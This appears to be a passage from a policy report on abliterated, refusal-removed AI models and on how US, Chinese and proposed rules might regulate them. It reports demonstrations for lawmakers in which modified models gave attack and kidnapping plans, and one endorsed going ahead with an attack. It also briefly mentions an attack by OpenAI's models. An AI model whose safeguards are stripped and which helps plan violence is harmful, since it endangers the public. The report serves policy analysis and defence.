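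On 22 April 2026, researchers from the counterterrorism centre NCITE gave lawmakers a live demonstration of abliterated models on Capitol Hill, according to NCITE (2026). Politico's account, reprinted by the House Homeland Security Committee as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), says the researchers had asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, while the abliterated one produced a step-by-step plan.

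The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said he had asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. This shows how readily the models comply, but not whether their plans would work. The organisers concealed the models' names, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

NCITE returned on 1 September with seven laptops on which members and their staff could try the models. One staffer got an attack plan from a model and asked whether to go ahead, and the reply was yes. NCITE reports that Representative Don Bacon hadn't known about abliterated models before the event. NCITE's director, Gina Ligon, said the centre was showing its findings to the people who would make the laws.

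No bill specifically about modified models is known to have followed either demonstration. The bills that were introduced had other causes. In July, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill to that month's attack by OpenAI's models.

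Such an order could be effective against a company that runs a model on its own servers. If the final law covered services like Abliteration.ai, the department might be able to shut down a modified model there. The order would have little effect on downloaded copies.

A broader draft bill was under negotiation in the Senate in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Blocking a release could keep dangerous weights from becoming public. But unless the law defined AI companies to include modifiers and hubs, it might leave modifiers and hubs without duties while also removing the state rules on original developers.

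### China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to companies that offer them to the public in mainland China. These companies must prevent prohibited content, including anything the government considers a threat to state power or national unity. If they find illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model and report it. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

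A company that offered the Chinese public an uncensored chatbot would almost certainly break these rules. Their effect on a hub is less clear, because storing weights for download isn't the same as generating text for users. But China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to stop the spread of prohibited information when they discover it, and the authorities could use this requirement to demand that a hub such as ModelScope remove a model.

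The Chinese rules cover a wider range of subjects than Western safety policies usually do. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* based test prompts on them, covering topics such as unauthorised strikes, criticism of the Communist Party, discrimination and unlabelled deepfakes. Even unmodified Chinese models often answered prompts in the China-specific categories, so the rules don't ensure that an official model refuses everything the government restricts. They also have little practical force over someone abroad who modifies a Qwen model and posts it on an American site.

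### Proposals for new duties

Tech Against Terrorism wants legal or regulatory obligations to extend to hubs, infrastructure companies and services that run models. It thinks these services should make proportionate checks on customers who make large-scale use of models without safeguards. Such services are easier to supervise than downloads because authorities can approach a single company.

This would work best for models too large to run on home computers. It would be less effective if a service moved to a country without such rules and accepted customers from anywhere. Checking every small customer would also be expensive and intrusive, which is presumably why the proposal focuses on large-scale use.

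According to WXXI News, the *International AI Safety Report* suggests that hubs limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. This would leave most uncensored models online. The report also acknowledges that "distinguishing legitimate from malicious uses can be difficult" once weights are public.

Weidmann objects to such restrictions because he fears they would reserve unrestricted AI for the powerful. He is also working to keep his refusal-removal tool available if Hugging Face and similar sites remove abliterated models. A law aimed only at hubs would therefore move some of this activity elsewhere, although casual users might not follow.

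Open-source developers can also point to the EU's own definition of an open licence, which includes the right to modify a model and share the result. A general ban on sharing modified versions would prevent much of what the Commission's exemption for open models is meant to encourage. A rule limited to the most capable models, or to services that sell access, would conflict less with that aim.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* proposes liability rules designed for decentralised AI, along with community norms and shared monitoring. It also suggests reducing demand for uncensored models by letting users or communities adjust a model's values to match their own. A novelist might then get a model that writes violent scenes but doesn't help with malware. This approach wouldn't satisfy people who want no restrictions.
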